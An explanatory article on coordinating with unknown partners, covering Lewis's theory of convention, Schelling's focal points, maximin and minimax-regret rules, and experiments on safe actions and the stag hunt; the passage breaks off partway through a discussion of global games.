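# Coordinating without a shared convention: maximin, focal points and play with unknown partners

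## What is the problem of coordinating without a shared convention?

In a coordination game, two or more players choose separately, each does well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination of choices fits. Two drivers who meet on an unmarked road can both keep left or both keep right. When a phone call drops, one person has to call back while the other waits. People usually coordinate without noticing because they share a convention. In a country where everyone drives on the right, for example, each driver keeps right. The problem arises when there is no such convention and the players have never met, cannot talk and must choose at the same moment.

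The economist Thomas Schelling posed this problem to groups of respondents in the 1950s, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on it in 1969. Machine learning researchers have since studied it as zero-shot coordination, in which agents that different people built or trained separately try to cooperate the first time they meet.

### Payoff tables, best replies and equilibria

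Game theorists write a coordination problem as a payoff table. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people, A and B, want to have dinner together. They can go to Luigi's or Fabio's, and neither cares which.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A picks a row and B picks a column. The cell where they cross shows A's payoff first and B's second. Each payoff measures how much that player likes the outcome. The usual assumption is that a player who is unsure what will happen compares average payoffs, so an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5.

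A best reply is the action that pays a player most against a given choice by the other. In the Luigi's column, A gets 1 for going to Luigi's and 0 for going to Fabio's, so A's best reply to Luigi's is Luigi's. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best reply to the others', so nobody would gain by changing alone. Both diners going to Luigi's is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Fabio's. In a third equilibrium, each diner tosses a coin. Against a partner who tosses a coin, either restaurant gives an expected payoff of one half, so tossing a coin is also a best reply, but the two miss each other half the time.

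None of this helps A decide where to go. The definition is a test for a given pair of choices, and here two sensible pairs pass it. A should go to Luigi's if B will and to Fabio's if B will, and B is in the same position. In *Convention*, Lewis followed the reasoning one would naturally try next. A tries to predict B's choice by working through B's reasoning. But that reasoning depends on what B expects A to do, so A must also work through B's attempt to reproduce A's reasoning, and so on. At each level, the conclusion is only that one should go where the other will, so the reasoning never selects Luigi's or Fabio's.

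The difficulty largely disappears when a game has only one equilibrium. Lewis proved this for two players whose interests coincide perfectly and who have finitely many actions. In such a game, some action is never a best reply to anything the other player might do. Removing it leaves a smaller game with the same property, so the step can be repeated until each player has one action left. Rational players who expect each other to be rational can follow this reasoning, but it doesn't apply to the restaurant game, which has no action to remove.

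A needs only enough confidence in what B will do, not certainty, and the payoffs determine how much is enough. In the restaurant example, anything above 50% is enough. Lewis gave another case in which a player who chooses the first action gains 3 if the other does too and loses 26 otherwise, while the second action yields 1 if both choose it and nothing otherwise. A player should then take the first action only if more than 90% confident that the other will. Someone who is 80% confident does better to take the second, even while expecting the other to take the first. In a more extreme case, Lewis imagined a millionaire who will share out a fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends in $10, but will keep whatever he receives if even one does not. Lewis would keep his $10, even though everyone would gain if everyone paid.

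### What a convention supplies

Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a situation that keeps coming up, provided that five things hold whenever it comes up:

1. everyone follows the regularity;
2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone wants any last person to follow it too, once all the rest do;
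5. there is some other regularity, incompatible with the first, of which the fourth condition would have been just as true.

All this must also be common knowledge in the group: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The second condition stops the regress. A driver in a country that drives on the right already expects others to keep right and does not have to reconstruct their reasoning. That expectation also keeps the practice going, since anyone who expects the others to conform has reason to conform. The fifth condition makes the convention arbitrary. Driving on the left would also have worked, so a stranger cannot figure out the local rule by thinking about roads.

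Lewis's account "still arguably constitutes the received view in philosophy", according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), although critics have disputed nearly every part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Margaret Gilbert's objection that a group can have a convention of sending thank-you notes even if hardly anyone still follows it. It also reports Tyler Burge's objection that an isolated people may believe theirs is the only possible language and still speak it by convention. Others reject the requirement of common knowledge. These disputes are about which practices count as conventions. They don't affect the points that matter for two strangers, which are that a convention works through expectations the players already hold and that a different one would have worked as well.

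A puzzle in Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960) shows what players lack without a convention. Two people have to meet in New York City. They have not been told where, have no earlier understanding, and cannot communicate. Each knows only that the other has the same instructions. This is the restaurant game with thousands of rows and columns in its payoff table. Any place in the city is an equilibrium if both people choose it, but two people who picked places at random would almost never meet.

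Yet most of Schelling's respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. This spot was a focal point, an outcome on which players converge because it stands out to all of them. In *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview by Aaron Steelman, Schelling traced the answer to student life. Many of the respondents were at Yale, at a time when most New England colleges admitted only men or only women. Couples from different colleges met in New York, and because every train ran to Grand Central, they met at the information desk. Later students, Schelling added, "almost never give that response". The respondents had no convention for meeting a stranger, but they could rely on a similar habit. Players who lack such a shared background have only the payoff table to guide them.

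### Three games

Three small games isolate different parts of the problem. In the matching game, two players each pick one of n options, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The restaurant game is the case n = 2. There are n equilibria in which the players match, all equally good. If one player picks at random, the players match with probability 1/n whatever the other does, so with ten options they match one time in ten on average. The options are also symmetric, because swapping any two of them for both players leaves the payoff table unchanged. The payoffs therefore give no reason to choose one option over another.

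Some problems that require players to act differently can still be described as "picking the same option". When a phone call drops, one player needs to ring back while the other waits. Lewis pointed out that one can redescribe the choices as "ring back if and only if I made the original call" and "ring back if and only if I did not", so that the two succeed exactly when they choose alike. In traffic, drivers can fail by doing the same thing. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, cite a video of two driverless Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other through.

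Hi-Lo removes the symmetry. Each player chooses High or Low:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost anyone would choose High here. But Low is the best reply to Low, so both choosing Low is also an equilibrium, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to discard it. If q is the chance that the partner chooses High, High is worth 10q and Low is worth 1 − q, so High is better whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9%. Although this threshold is very low, a player who asks only for best replies still needs a reason to think that q exceeds it.

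The third game is Cat and Dog, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) devised in *Off-Belief Learning* to test learning programs. Alice and Bob share every payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. A wall separates them. Alice sees an animal on her side, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and has three kinds of move. She can quit, which ends the game. She can remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which deducts 5 from their shared payoff. Or she can signal, with no deduction, by turning on a lamp on Bob's side or leaving it off. Unless Alice has quit, Bob then names an animal or declines to guess.

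| Alice's move | Bob's reply | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Quits | none | 1 |
| Reveals the animal | names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Signals with the lamp | guesses right | 10 |
| Signals with the lamp | guesses wrong | −10 |
| Signals with the lamp | declines | 0.5 |

Alice and Bob still have a coordination problem even though Bob moves after Alice. For the lamp to carry information, they need a code, either on for cat and off for dog or the reverse. Alice chooses a code when she signals and Bob chooses one when he reads the signal, but neither sees the other's choice. Choosing a code is therefore a matching game with n = 2, in which they gain 10 if their codes match and lose 10 if they don't.

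Alice's moves rest on different assumptions about Bob. Quitting gets her 1 whoever Bob is. Revealing gets her 5 if Bob is sensible, meaning that he wants the payoff and will name the animal in front of him. That assumption is mild, but if a Bob who is not sensible would name the wrong animal, revealing beats quitting only when Alice is more than 80% sure that Bob is sensible. Signalling works only if Bob is sensible and also happens to use Alice's code.

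How likely must a shared code be before Alice should use the lamp? Suppose that Bob will guess, and let p be the chance that he has the same code. With probability p the pair earn 10, and with probability 1 − p Bob reads the lamp backwards and they lose 10. Signalling is then worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Revealing to a sensible Bob is worth 5. Signalling with the lamp is better only if 20p − 10 > 5, or p > 0.75. If Alice has no idea which code Bob uses, p = 0.5 and signalling is worth 0 on average, which is less than quitting.

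The 75% threshold depends on what Bob does when he lacks the code. If he would toss a coin instead of reading the lamp backwards, half of those guesses would be right, and any chance of a shared code above 50% is enough. If he would decline, the pair still get 0.5, and the threshold drops to about 47%. When Bob has only the lamp to go on, guessing beats declining if he thinks he is more than 52.5% likely to be right. Even a slightly overconfident Bob will therefore guess, and Alice has to allow for that.

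Hayler and colleagues, who gave the game to language models, treat revealing as the optimal play between agents that have not communicated before. That seems right as long as neither player has real evidence about the other's code. If Alice had good reason to put p at 90%, she would expect 8 from the lamp and would give up 3 by revealing.

### What a player can assume about a partner

The three moves in Cat and Dog correspond to three points on a longer scale. From the weakest assumption to the strongest, a player might suppose:

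1. Nothing about the partner. Alice quits and takes 1.
2. That the partner is rational, and will choose well given what he can see. Alice reveals and the pair get 5. In Hi-Lo this much does not yet exclude Low, since Low is a rational choice for someone who expects Low.
3. That the partner reasons from the same payoffs in the same way. This gives some hope in Hi-Lo, where the payoffs single out one outcome as better for both. It adds nothing in the matching game or to the choice between lamp codes, because there the payoffs treat the alternatives alike.
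4. That the same things stand out to the partner. Now the labels count, meaning the names, positions and looks of the options as distinct from what they pay. A landmark can settle a meeting place, and if a lit lamp suggested "cat" to both players it could lift p above 75%. The danger is that a player mistakes a private association for a common one. In one game that Hayler and colleagues recorded, two language models each took a code to be the natural one, and they were opposite codes.
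5. That the partner comes from the same training rule. The people who build the agents agree beforehand on a general method of training, one that does not mention any particular game, and then train their agents separately. They may not agree on how to play Cat and Dog. They may agree on a method that steers agents away from arbitrary codes, in which case both Alices reveal.

The last step is somewhat different in kind from the others because it requires designers to agree on a training method. Even then, different things could stand out to two agents trained by the same rule. This step ranks as the strongest because strangers who meet by chance can hardly ever count on such an agreement. An agreement on the code itself would go one step further and remove the coordination problem, since Alice would signal and collect 10 every time.

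## What can an agent guarantee if it assumes nothing about its partner?

An agent that knows nothing about its partner can still use its own payoffs to work out the worst result of each choice. Under the maximin rule, it takes the choice whose worst result is best. In Cat and Dog, an Alice who assumes nothing about Bob therefore quits, because quitting guarantees her 1, while the worst result is −15 for revealing (if Bob names the wrong animal) and −10 for signalling.

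In the matching game, comparing the worst results of single options doesn't help a player choose, because each of the n options earns 0 if the partner picks a different one. Choosing at random with equal chances guarantees an average of 1/n whatever the partner picks, and no other mixture guarantees as much. If the chances are uneven, some option has a chance below 1/n, and the player averages less than 1/n if the partner picks that option.

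This 1/n is the player's security level, the average payoff a maximin player can guarantee whatever the partner does. With four options it is 0.25, though the payoff in any single round is 1 or 0. The guarantee holds only if the partner cannot see the draw before choosing, as when both choose at the same time.

The rule comes from the study of zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that when such a game has two players and finitely many actions, the largest average win one player can guarantee equals the smallest average loss the other can guarantee. Each player has a mixture of actions that achieves this, as Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* sets out. A cautious player gives up nothing against a competent opponent in these games, because the opponent is trying to bring about the worst result. From 1939, the statistician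 Abraham Wald applied the rule to decisions under uncertainty, with nature in the opponent's place.

Maximin has practical advantages outside zero-sum games too. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that a maximin player needs to know only its own payoffs and can compute its mixed strategy efficiently, even in large two-player games. No known algorithm for finding mixed Nash equilibria is comparably fast.

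### Two cautious rules in Hi-Lo

In Hi-Lo, High and Low both have a worst result of 0, so once again the player has to mix. Let p be the chance of playing High. Against a partner who plays High the player earns 10p on average, and against a partner who plays Low, 1 − p. Raising p increases one figure and lowers the other, so the smaller of the two is as large as possible when they are equal:

10p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/11.

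The player then guarantees itself 10/11, or about 0.91, on average by playing Low ten times out of eleven. When two such players meet, both choose High with probability 1/121 and both choose Low with probability 100/121. Each earns an average of (10 + 100)/121 = 10/11, although each would earn 10 if both chose High.

A maximin player's mixture gives the same average payoff, 0.91, whatever the partner does. This protects the player from a bad partner but also keeps the player from gaining from a better one, such as someone who always plays High.

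Minimax regret is another rule for a player who has no idea what the partner will do. Regret is the gap between what the player got and what the best reply would have got. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) traces the rule to decision theory, where Jürg Niehans in 1948 and Leonard Savage in 1951 proposed it independently. Halpern and Pass recommend it for games because Nash equilibrium implicitly requires players to know each other's strategies, and people who meet only once are unlikely to know them.

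A player who must choose a single action in Hi-Lo would take High under this rule. High falls short by at most 1, when the partner plays Low, while Low can fall short by 10. With mixtures, the average shortfall is 10 − 10p against High and p against Low. The larger of these is smallest when

10 − 10p = p, which gives p = 10/11.

A regret minimizer chooses High and Low with the maximin player's probabilities swapped. Two regret minimizers both choose High with probability 100/121 and both choose Low with probability 1/121, so each earns 1001/121, or about 8.3, on average.

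| How A plays | Chance of High | A's payoff if B plays High | A's payoff if B plays Low | A's payoff if B plays the same way | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 9.09 |
| Minimax regret | 10/11 | 9.09 | 0.09 | 8.27 | 0.91 |
| Always High | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Maximin and regret minimization both sound cautious, but they can lead to opposite choices. A maximin player maximizes the payoff it can secure in the worst case. Since a match on Low yields only 1, the player needs to put a great deal of weight on Low to secure anything worth having if the partner plays Low. A regret minimizer limits how much it could lose by choosing wrongly. That loss is at most 1 if the partner plays Low but can reach 10 if the partner plays High, so the player puts most of the weight on High.

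Renou and Schlag (2008), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, object to maximin on this ground. In a numerical version of their example, one action has payoffs of 0, 100 and 49.5 in three possible situations, and another has payoffs of 0.01, 1 and 50. A maximin player takes the second action because its worst payoff is higher by 0.01, and gives up 99 points in the second situation. A regret minimizer takes the first action, which is never more than half a point worse than the other.

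The difference grows when there are several good options. Halpern and Pass consider a game with three options, in which matching on either of the first two yields k and matching on the third yields 1. When k is above 2, a regret minimizer splits evenly between the first two and never plays the third. With k = 10, two such players match half the time and get 5 on average. A maximin player would choose the third option five times out of six, to guarantee an average of 0.83.

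In the matching game, by contrast, both rules give the even mixture. The best reply always has a payoff of 1, so a player's regret is 1 minus the payoff, and minimizing the largest regret is the same as maximizing the smallest payoff.

Minimizing regret has its own drawback, which is that adding an action the agent would never take can change its decision. Suppose A has a third action in Hi-Lo that pays 20 if the partner plays Low and loses 100 if the partner plays High. A regret minimizer restricted to single actions would never take it, because it could fall 110 short of the best available payoff. But the new action raises the best payoff against Low to 20. High can now fall 20 short and Low only 19, so A switches from High to Low. Renou and Schlag accept this kind of dependence and note that in experiments, people's choice between two options also varies with what else is on offer.

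Minimizing regret also doesn't always favour the outcome with the higher payoff. In another game that Halpern and Pass discuss, two players get 10 each if both choose b and 1 each if both choose a. If only one chooses b, that player loses 10 and the other gets 0. Choosing b can therefore leave a player 11 worse off than the best reply to the partner's action, while choosing a can leave them at most 10 worse off, so regret minimizers restricted to single actions choose a and get 1 each. Halpern and Pass show that in symmetric coordination games with two actions, this rule always leads to the risk-dominant outcome, the one whose action does better against a partner equally likely to take either. In Hi-Lo, that outcome is also the better one for both players.

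Some evidence that the rule does well against strangers comes from a different game, the Traveler's Dilemma. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage, and each traveller claims between $2 and $100. Both receive the lower claim, plus $2 for whoever made it and minus $2 for the other. If the claims are equal, each traveller gets that amount. The only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. Claims from $96 to $100 have the smallest regret, and if each player assumes that the other will stay in that range, $97 is the best of them. Halpern and Pass cite a contest in which 51 members of the Game Theory Society submitted entries. The entry of $97 did best against the whole field, averaging $85.09, while $2 averaged $3.92. The field favoured high claims, though, since 33 of the 45 people who named a single figure claimed $95 or more.

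### How much ignorance does the disagreement need?

Total ignorance is an extreme assumption. Renou and Schlag also study a player who has an expectation but does not fully trust it. The partner does what the player expects with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise may do anything.

In Hi-Lo, this removes most of the conflict between the rules. Suppose A expects High but allows an 80% chance that B will do something else (ε = 0.8). The chance of High is still at least 20%, well above the 1/11 that High needs, so A should play High under either rule. The same holds for any ε up to 10/11. If A instead expects both to play Low, playing Low is justified only while ε is at most 1/11.

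A maximin player plays mostly Low only because it won't assume even a 9% chance that its partner plays High. Most people would put the chance much higher, since High is better for both players, but that is already an assumption about the partner.

### A guarantee as good as an equilibrium

Maximin looks wasteful in Hi-Lo. It looks much better when the players want to coordinate but disagree about where. In the game called Battle of the Sexes, A now prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's, though each would still rather eat together than alone.

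| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The game has two equilibria in which A and B meet, and a mixed equilibrium in which each goes to their preferred restaurant with probability 2/3. If B plays this mixture, A's expected payoff is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from going to Luigi's and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from going to Fabio's.

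Now suppose A ignores B's payoffs and plays maximin. If A goes to Luigi's with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p when B goes to Luigi's and 1 − p when B goes to Fabio's. These are equal at p = 1/3, which guarantees A an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever B does. A's average payoff in the mixed equilibrium is also 2/3, but if A uses its equilibrium mixture and B always goes to Fabio's, A gets only 1/3.

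In *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, a paper mainly about zero-sum games, Aumann and Maschler (1972) asked why anyone would play the equilibrium mixture. Their example was sharper than Battle of the Sexes because its only equilibrium was mixed, so the players had no better equilibrium to aim for. According to *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014), they didn't know what to recommend but thought maximin seemed preferable. John Harsanyi had argued in 1966 that players in such games should use maximin. Aumann wrote in 1985, in a passage that Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote, that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

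Two maximin players are not best-replying to each other. A maximin B goes to Luigi's with probability 2/3. If A knows this, A should go to Luigi's every time and earn 4/3 on average. Likewise, B should go to Fabio's every time, and if both act on this reasoning they get nothing. It is therefore hard to argue that each player should expect the other to play maximin. Maximin is easier to defend for a player who has no expectations about the other, as this section assumes. Equilibrium play is not secure for such a player. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that players who aim at different equilibria can each end up below their security level. If A aims for the equilibrium at Luigi's and B for the one at Fabio's, both get 0, when either could have secured 2/3.

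Hargreaves Heap and Seven also show that two maximin players can sometimes each earn more than in any Nash equilibrium. Apart from knife-edge cases, this requires one player to have at least three actions and the other at least two. It cannot happen when the players always receive the same payoff, as in Hi-Lo or Cat and Dog, because the best outcome in the table is then an equilibrium.

### How close do guarantees come to equilibrium payoffs?

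*Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011), first presented in 2002, applies Aumann's observation to the design of agents for networks full of other people's software. Someone building such an agent would want to know how general the coincidence in Battle of the Sexes is.

The basic result concerns games with two players and two actions each, where no action is always at least as good as the other and a player's payoffs contain no ties against a given choice by the partner. If a player's best guarantee requires a mixture of both actions, it equals that player's expected payoff in a Nash equilibrium. When agreement on one option pays a player a, agreement on the other pays c, and disagreement pays nothing, both figures are

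ac / (a + c).

A mixed maximin strategy guarantees an agent an expected payoff of 1/2 in the restaurant game where neither diner cares which place they choose, 2/3 in Battle of the Sexes and 10/11 in Hi-Lo.

Without the condition about mixing, the guarantee can be lower than the equilibrium payoff. Tennenholtz gives a game in which the row player gets 100 or 40 from the first action and 60 or 50 from the second, depending on what the partner does. The most this player can guarantee is 50, by always taking the second action, while the player's expected payoff in the only equilibrium is 52.

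Tennenholtz proves a similar result for games with more than two options in which each player's payoff depends only on which options the two choose, not on who chooses which. If such a game has an equilibrium in which both players choose every option with positive probability, a player can guarantee their payoff from that equilibrium. The partner's equilibrium mixture makes all the player's options equally good. Since swapping the two choices doesn't change the payoff, the player can adopt that mixture and earn the same amount whatever the partner does. In the matching game with n options, the guaranteed payoff is again 1/n.

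These results compare the guarantee with a mixed equilibrium, which is a weak benchmark in a coordination game because players in a mixed equilibrium sometimes fail to coordinate. In Hi-Lo, a player can guarantee the mixed equilibrium's expected payoff, but this is only one eleventh of what each player gets when both choose High. In the matching game with ten options, the guarantee is a tenth of the payoff from a sure match.

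The guarantee means more in Tennenholtz's model of network traffic. Many agents each send a message down one of two lines, and the value of a line falls in proportion to the number of messages on it. If the slower line is at least half as fast as the other, an agent that picks a line at random, with somewhat more weight on the slower one, can guarantee about 8/9 of an equilibrium payoff as the number of agents grows. That equilibrium is a good outcome, because the traffic spreads out until both lines give nearly the same payoff. If the two speeds may differ by any amount, the figure falls to 3/4. These guarantees are possible because no single other agent can do much damage, whereas in a two-player coordination game one partner can ruin the outcome.

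### Is a partner with the same goal an adversary?

In a passage on maximin that Ismail quotes, Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who built the first general theory of games, defined a player's secure amount as what he can get "even assuming that his opponent is guided by the desire to inflict a loss". That assumption looks absurd in Hi-Lo or Cat and Dog, because the partner receives the same payoff and could hurt the player only by suffering the same loss.

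But a partner can do as much damage as an adversary without being hostile. In the matching game, a partner who wants to match but has settled on a different option leaves the player with 0, the worst an enemy could do. If Bob uses the opposite lamp code, the pair loses 10 even though he is trying to earn it. Tennenholtz adds that machines fail, and that a designer should assume as little as possible about the rationality of other people's agents. Any of these problems can hurt an agent that relies on its partner to play an equilibrium strategy.

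This reply shows that the worst case can happen, but not that a player should consider only the worst case. In Hi-Lo, always playing High is worth 10q when the partner plays High with probability q, and maximin is worth 10/11 whatever q is. Maximin therefore earns more only if the partner plays Low more than ten times out of eleven, so an occasional error doesn't justify it. Likewise, if Bob misnames the animal in front of him one time in twenty, revealing is still worth 4 to Alice, compared with the 1 she gets by quitting. Maximin makes sense when a player cannot put any limit on how likely a bad partner is, or cannot accept the bad outcome even once. In the second case, a mixture that is safe only on average gives little protection, and the player needs a safe action like quitting.

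### Worst cases among sensible partners

A compromise is to consider the worst case only among partners who would not act against their own interests. In Cat and Dog, Alice then reveals instead of quitting, because revealing now guarantees 5. This doesn't help in the lamp example, because a Bob who uses the opposite code can still be acting in his own interests.

Tennenholtz's analysis of auctions relies on an exclusion of this kind. The highest bidder wins an item and pays the amount bid, and each bidder knows only how the others' valuations are distributed. Tennenholtz shows that a bidder can guarantee at least 1/e, about 37%, of the expected equilibrium payoff however many rivals there are. This result assumes that no rival bids more than the item is worth to that rival. If rivals could overbid without limit, they could win every time, and the bidder would be guaranteed nothing.

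Ismail shows how much can hang on a single implausible action. The starting point is a version of Aumann and Maschler's game, in which A can guarantee 3 and B can guarantee 4 by mixing a and b. Ismail then gives both players a third action, called "trick". With 0.1 as the small penalty, the table is:

| | B plays a | B plays b | B plays trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays a | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | −0.1, 0 |
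| A plays b | 1, 13 | 5, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| A plays trick | 0, −0.1 | 0, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

A maximin player must now play trick and accept a payoff of 0, because any other choice risks −0.1. Yet when both players use their old mixtures, B expects 4 and would lose all of it by playing trick. The old pair of mixtures is still an equilibrium after the new action is added, because neither player would gain by switching, but the old guarantee no longer holds.

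Ismail's remedy is to let the players consider a possible agreement, which they can reach by reasoning, without talking. Each player works out the worst that could happen if they stick to it, assuming the other player either sticks to it too or departs from it in a way that raises their own payoff. This rules out playing trick, so A's old mixture again has a worst case of 3. *One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2019) develops this into a general criterion, under which the players look for agreements where nobody's worst case can improve without making someone else's worse. The approach assumes that players do not harm themselves in order to harm others.

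In Hi-Lo this criterion selects High. Nobody gains by departing from an agreement on High, so its worst case is 10, compared with 1 for an agreement on Low. This result assumes that both players measure their choices against the same agreement, which is a stronger assumption than that the partner is rational. A rational partner who expects Low will play Low, and High then earns nothing. If A can assume only that its partner is rational, the most A can guarantee in Hi-Lo is still 10/11.

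Even Ismail's criterion does not help in the matching game, because each of the n possible agreements has a worst case of 1 and nothing in the payoffs distinguishes them.

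## Do people choose the safe action when they cannot predict their partner?

Maximin is a rule for a player who knows nothing about the partner. Experimenters can test whether people behave similarly by offering them a safe action, whose payoff depends little or not at all on what the partner does. Kelsey and le Roux (2014) did this in *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game* by adding an action with a sure payment to Battle of the Sexes.

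### A sure payment in Battle of the Sexes

In their version the row player has two actions and the column player has three.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Middle | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 0, 0 | 300, 100 | 50, x |
| Row plays Bottom | 100, 300 | 0, 0 | 55, x |

The players can coordinate on Top and Middle, which the row player prefers, or on Bottom and Left, which the column player prefers. Right is the safe action because it gives the column player x whatever the row player does.

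Eighty students in New Delhi and Exeter played six rounds each, always in the same role. The sure payment x was 230 in the first round, then 120, 200, 170, 260 and 60. No one learned the others' choices until the end, so each round was close to a first meeting.

At x = 120, 73% of the column players chose Right, the sure payment, and at x = 260, 98% did. At x = 60 the share was 30%, which is surprising because a column player can average 75 against either Top or Bottom by playing Left a quarter of the time and Middle the rest of the time. Kelsey and le Roux suggest that some students had got used to choosing Right by the last round. Some may also have avoided the mixture because it can leave them with nothing, while Right always pays 60.

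In equilibrium, nobody would choose Right at any of these values. When x is above 100, Right gives the column player more than Middle whatever the row player does, so the row player can rule out Middle. Bottom then gives the row player more than Top, whether the column player chooses Left (100 against 0) or Right (55 against 50). A column player who follows this reasoning expects Bottom and chooses Left, which gives a payoff of 300.

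Most column players did not count on that, and they were right not to, because the row players chose Top and Bottom about equally often. Against them, Left earned 150 on average and Middle earned 50. The sure payment was therefore the best choice at 170, 200, 230 and 260, even for someone who cared only about average earnings. It was less than Left's average only at 60 and 120. The 98% who took 260 may not have been cautious. The 73% who took 120 are better evidence of caution, since they gave up 30 on average.

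### Is it aversion to unknown odds?

Kelsey and le Roux attribute these choices to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of acting on odds one does not know. In their model, a player has a best guess about the partner but does not fully trust it. The player values an action at

δ × [α × worst payoff + (1 − α) × best payoff] + (1 − δ) × expected payoff.

Here δ measures how far the player distrusts the guess and α measures pessimism, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A player with δ = 0 compares expected payoffs. A player with δ = 1 and α = 1 looks only at the worst payoff, as a maximin player does when choosing among single actions.

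Suppose a fully pessimistic column player's best guess is that the row player will choose Bottom. Left then has an expected payoff of 300 and a worst payoff of 0, so it is worth 300(1 − δ). With δ = 0.5, a value in line with an earlier study of individual decisions, Left is worth 150, so the player should take a sure payment of 170 but not one of 120. To account for the many students who took 120, Kelsey and le Roux raise δ to about 0.6.

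Choosing δ after seeing the results makes this a weak test. Much less distrust would explain the choice of the sure 120 if the column players expected Top and Bottom equally often, which is how often they occurred. Left is then worth 150(1 − δ), so the sure 120 is better for any δ above 0.2. Ordinary risk aversion would also explain the choice, because many people would prefer a sure 120 to a coin toss for 300 or nothing, even though they know the odds. Kelsey and le Roux propose separating distrust from risk aversion by pairing column players with a computer that chooses Top and Bottom at known frequencies, but they did not run this experiment.

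Between games, the same students also bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, which tested their attitude to unknown odds. The urn held 30 red balls and 60 that were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. When red and blue both paid 100, 57 of the 80 students preferred red, for which they knew the odds. But most would not accept a much smaller prize to know the odds. In three rounds where red paid 95, 90 or 80 and the other colours still paid 100, 37 students never chose red. The correlation between betting on red and choosing Right in the game was close to zero.

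Kelsey and le Roux conclude that a person's attitude to ambiguity varies with the situation. People can naturally treat blue and yellow as equally likely when drawing from an urn, but they have no such obvious guess about what a stranger will do. Kelsey and le Roux may be right, but the result could also have explanations unrelated to ambiguity.

One such explanation is a cognitive hierarchy, in which players best-reply to partners who think fewer steps ahead than they do. A column player who thinks the row player picks at random expects Left to pay 150 on average, and so takes a sure 200 instead. Kelsey and le Roux object that such models fit the data easily because the modeller can freely adjust how many steps people take. But a cognitive hierarchy may help explain why row players chose Top more often than Bottom when x was 200, a result that puzzled them. Against a column player who picks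 at random, Top pays about 117 on average and Bottom about 52. (Kelsey and le Roux have this row player choosing Bottom, but the payoffs favour Top.) A column player who expects Top has even less reason to choose Left. At x = 120, Right is the better choice for any column player who puts the chance of Bottom below 40%.

### The stag hunt and risk dominance

In Battle of the Sexes the players disagree about where to coordinate, which gives each of them a reason to doubt the other. The stag hunt removes that disagreement. Its name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, while each could catch a smaller animal alone. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, gave students several versions, including this one:

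| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 90, 90 | 20, 65 |
| Hare | 65, 20 | 60, 60 |

Both players choosing Stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Hare. The Stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning it is better for both players than the Hare equilibrium. But Hare is much safer, since it yields at least 60, while Stag yields only 20 if the partner chooses Hare.

If q is the chance that the partner chooses Stag, then Stag is worth 90q + 20(1 − q) and Hare is worth 65q + 60(1 − q). Stag is better when

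25q > 40(1 − q), or q > 0.615.

Stag therefore has the higher expected payoff only if a player is more than about 62% confident that the partner will also choose Stag. If the partner is equally likely to take either action, Stag has an expected payoff of 55 and Hare 62.5, so the Hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. In any game of this kind, the risk-dominant equilibrium is Stag if the confidence Stag requires is below 50% and Hare if it is above 50%.

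John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance in 1988 as a way to choose between equilibria, although their theory gave payoff dominance priority. The 50% benchmark can look arbitrary. A player who has no idea what the partner will do might treat the two actions as equally likely, but players who both know the payoff table could just as well expect each other to choose Stag.

### How slight doubt about the payoffs favours the safe outcome

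Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a deeper reason for the benchmark in 1993. They studied "global games", in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. Even tiny errors can leave the risk-dominant outcome as the only one consistent with careful reasoning.

A simplified stag hunt shows how. Suppose that a player who chooses Stag gets 100 if the partner also chooses it and nothing otherwise, while a player who chooses Hare gets s whatever the partner does. If both players know that s is 80, both choosing Stag and both choosing Hare are equilibria. Now suppose that s could have been almost anything, including more than 100 or less than 0, and that each player sees only a private estimate of s that is off by at most 1.

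1. A player whose estimate is above 100 chooses Hare, because Stag can never pay more than 100.
2. A player whose estimate is just below 100 thinks that the partner's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower. The partner therefore has roughly an even chance or more of being above 100 and choosing Hare. Stag is worth at most about 50, so this player chooses Hare as well.
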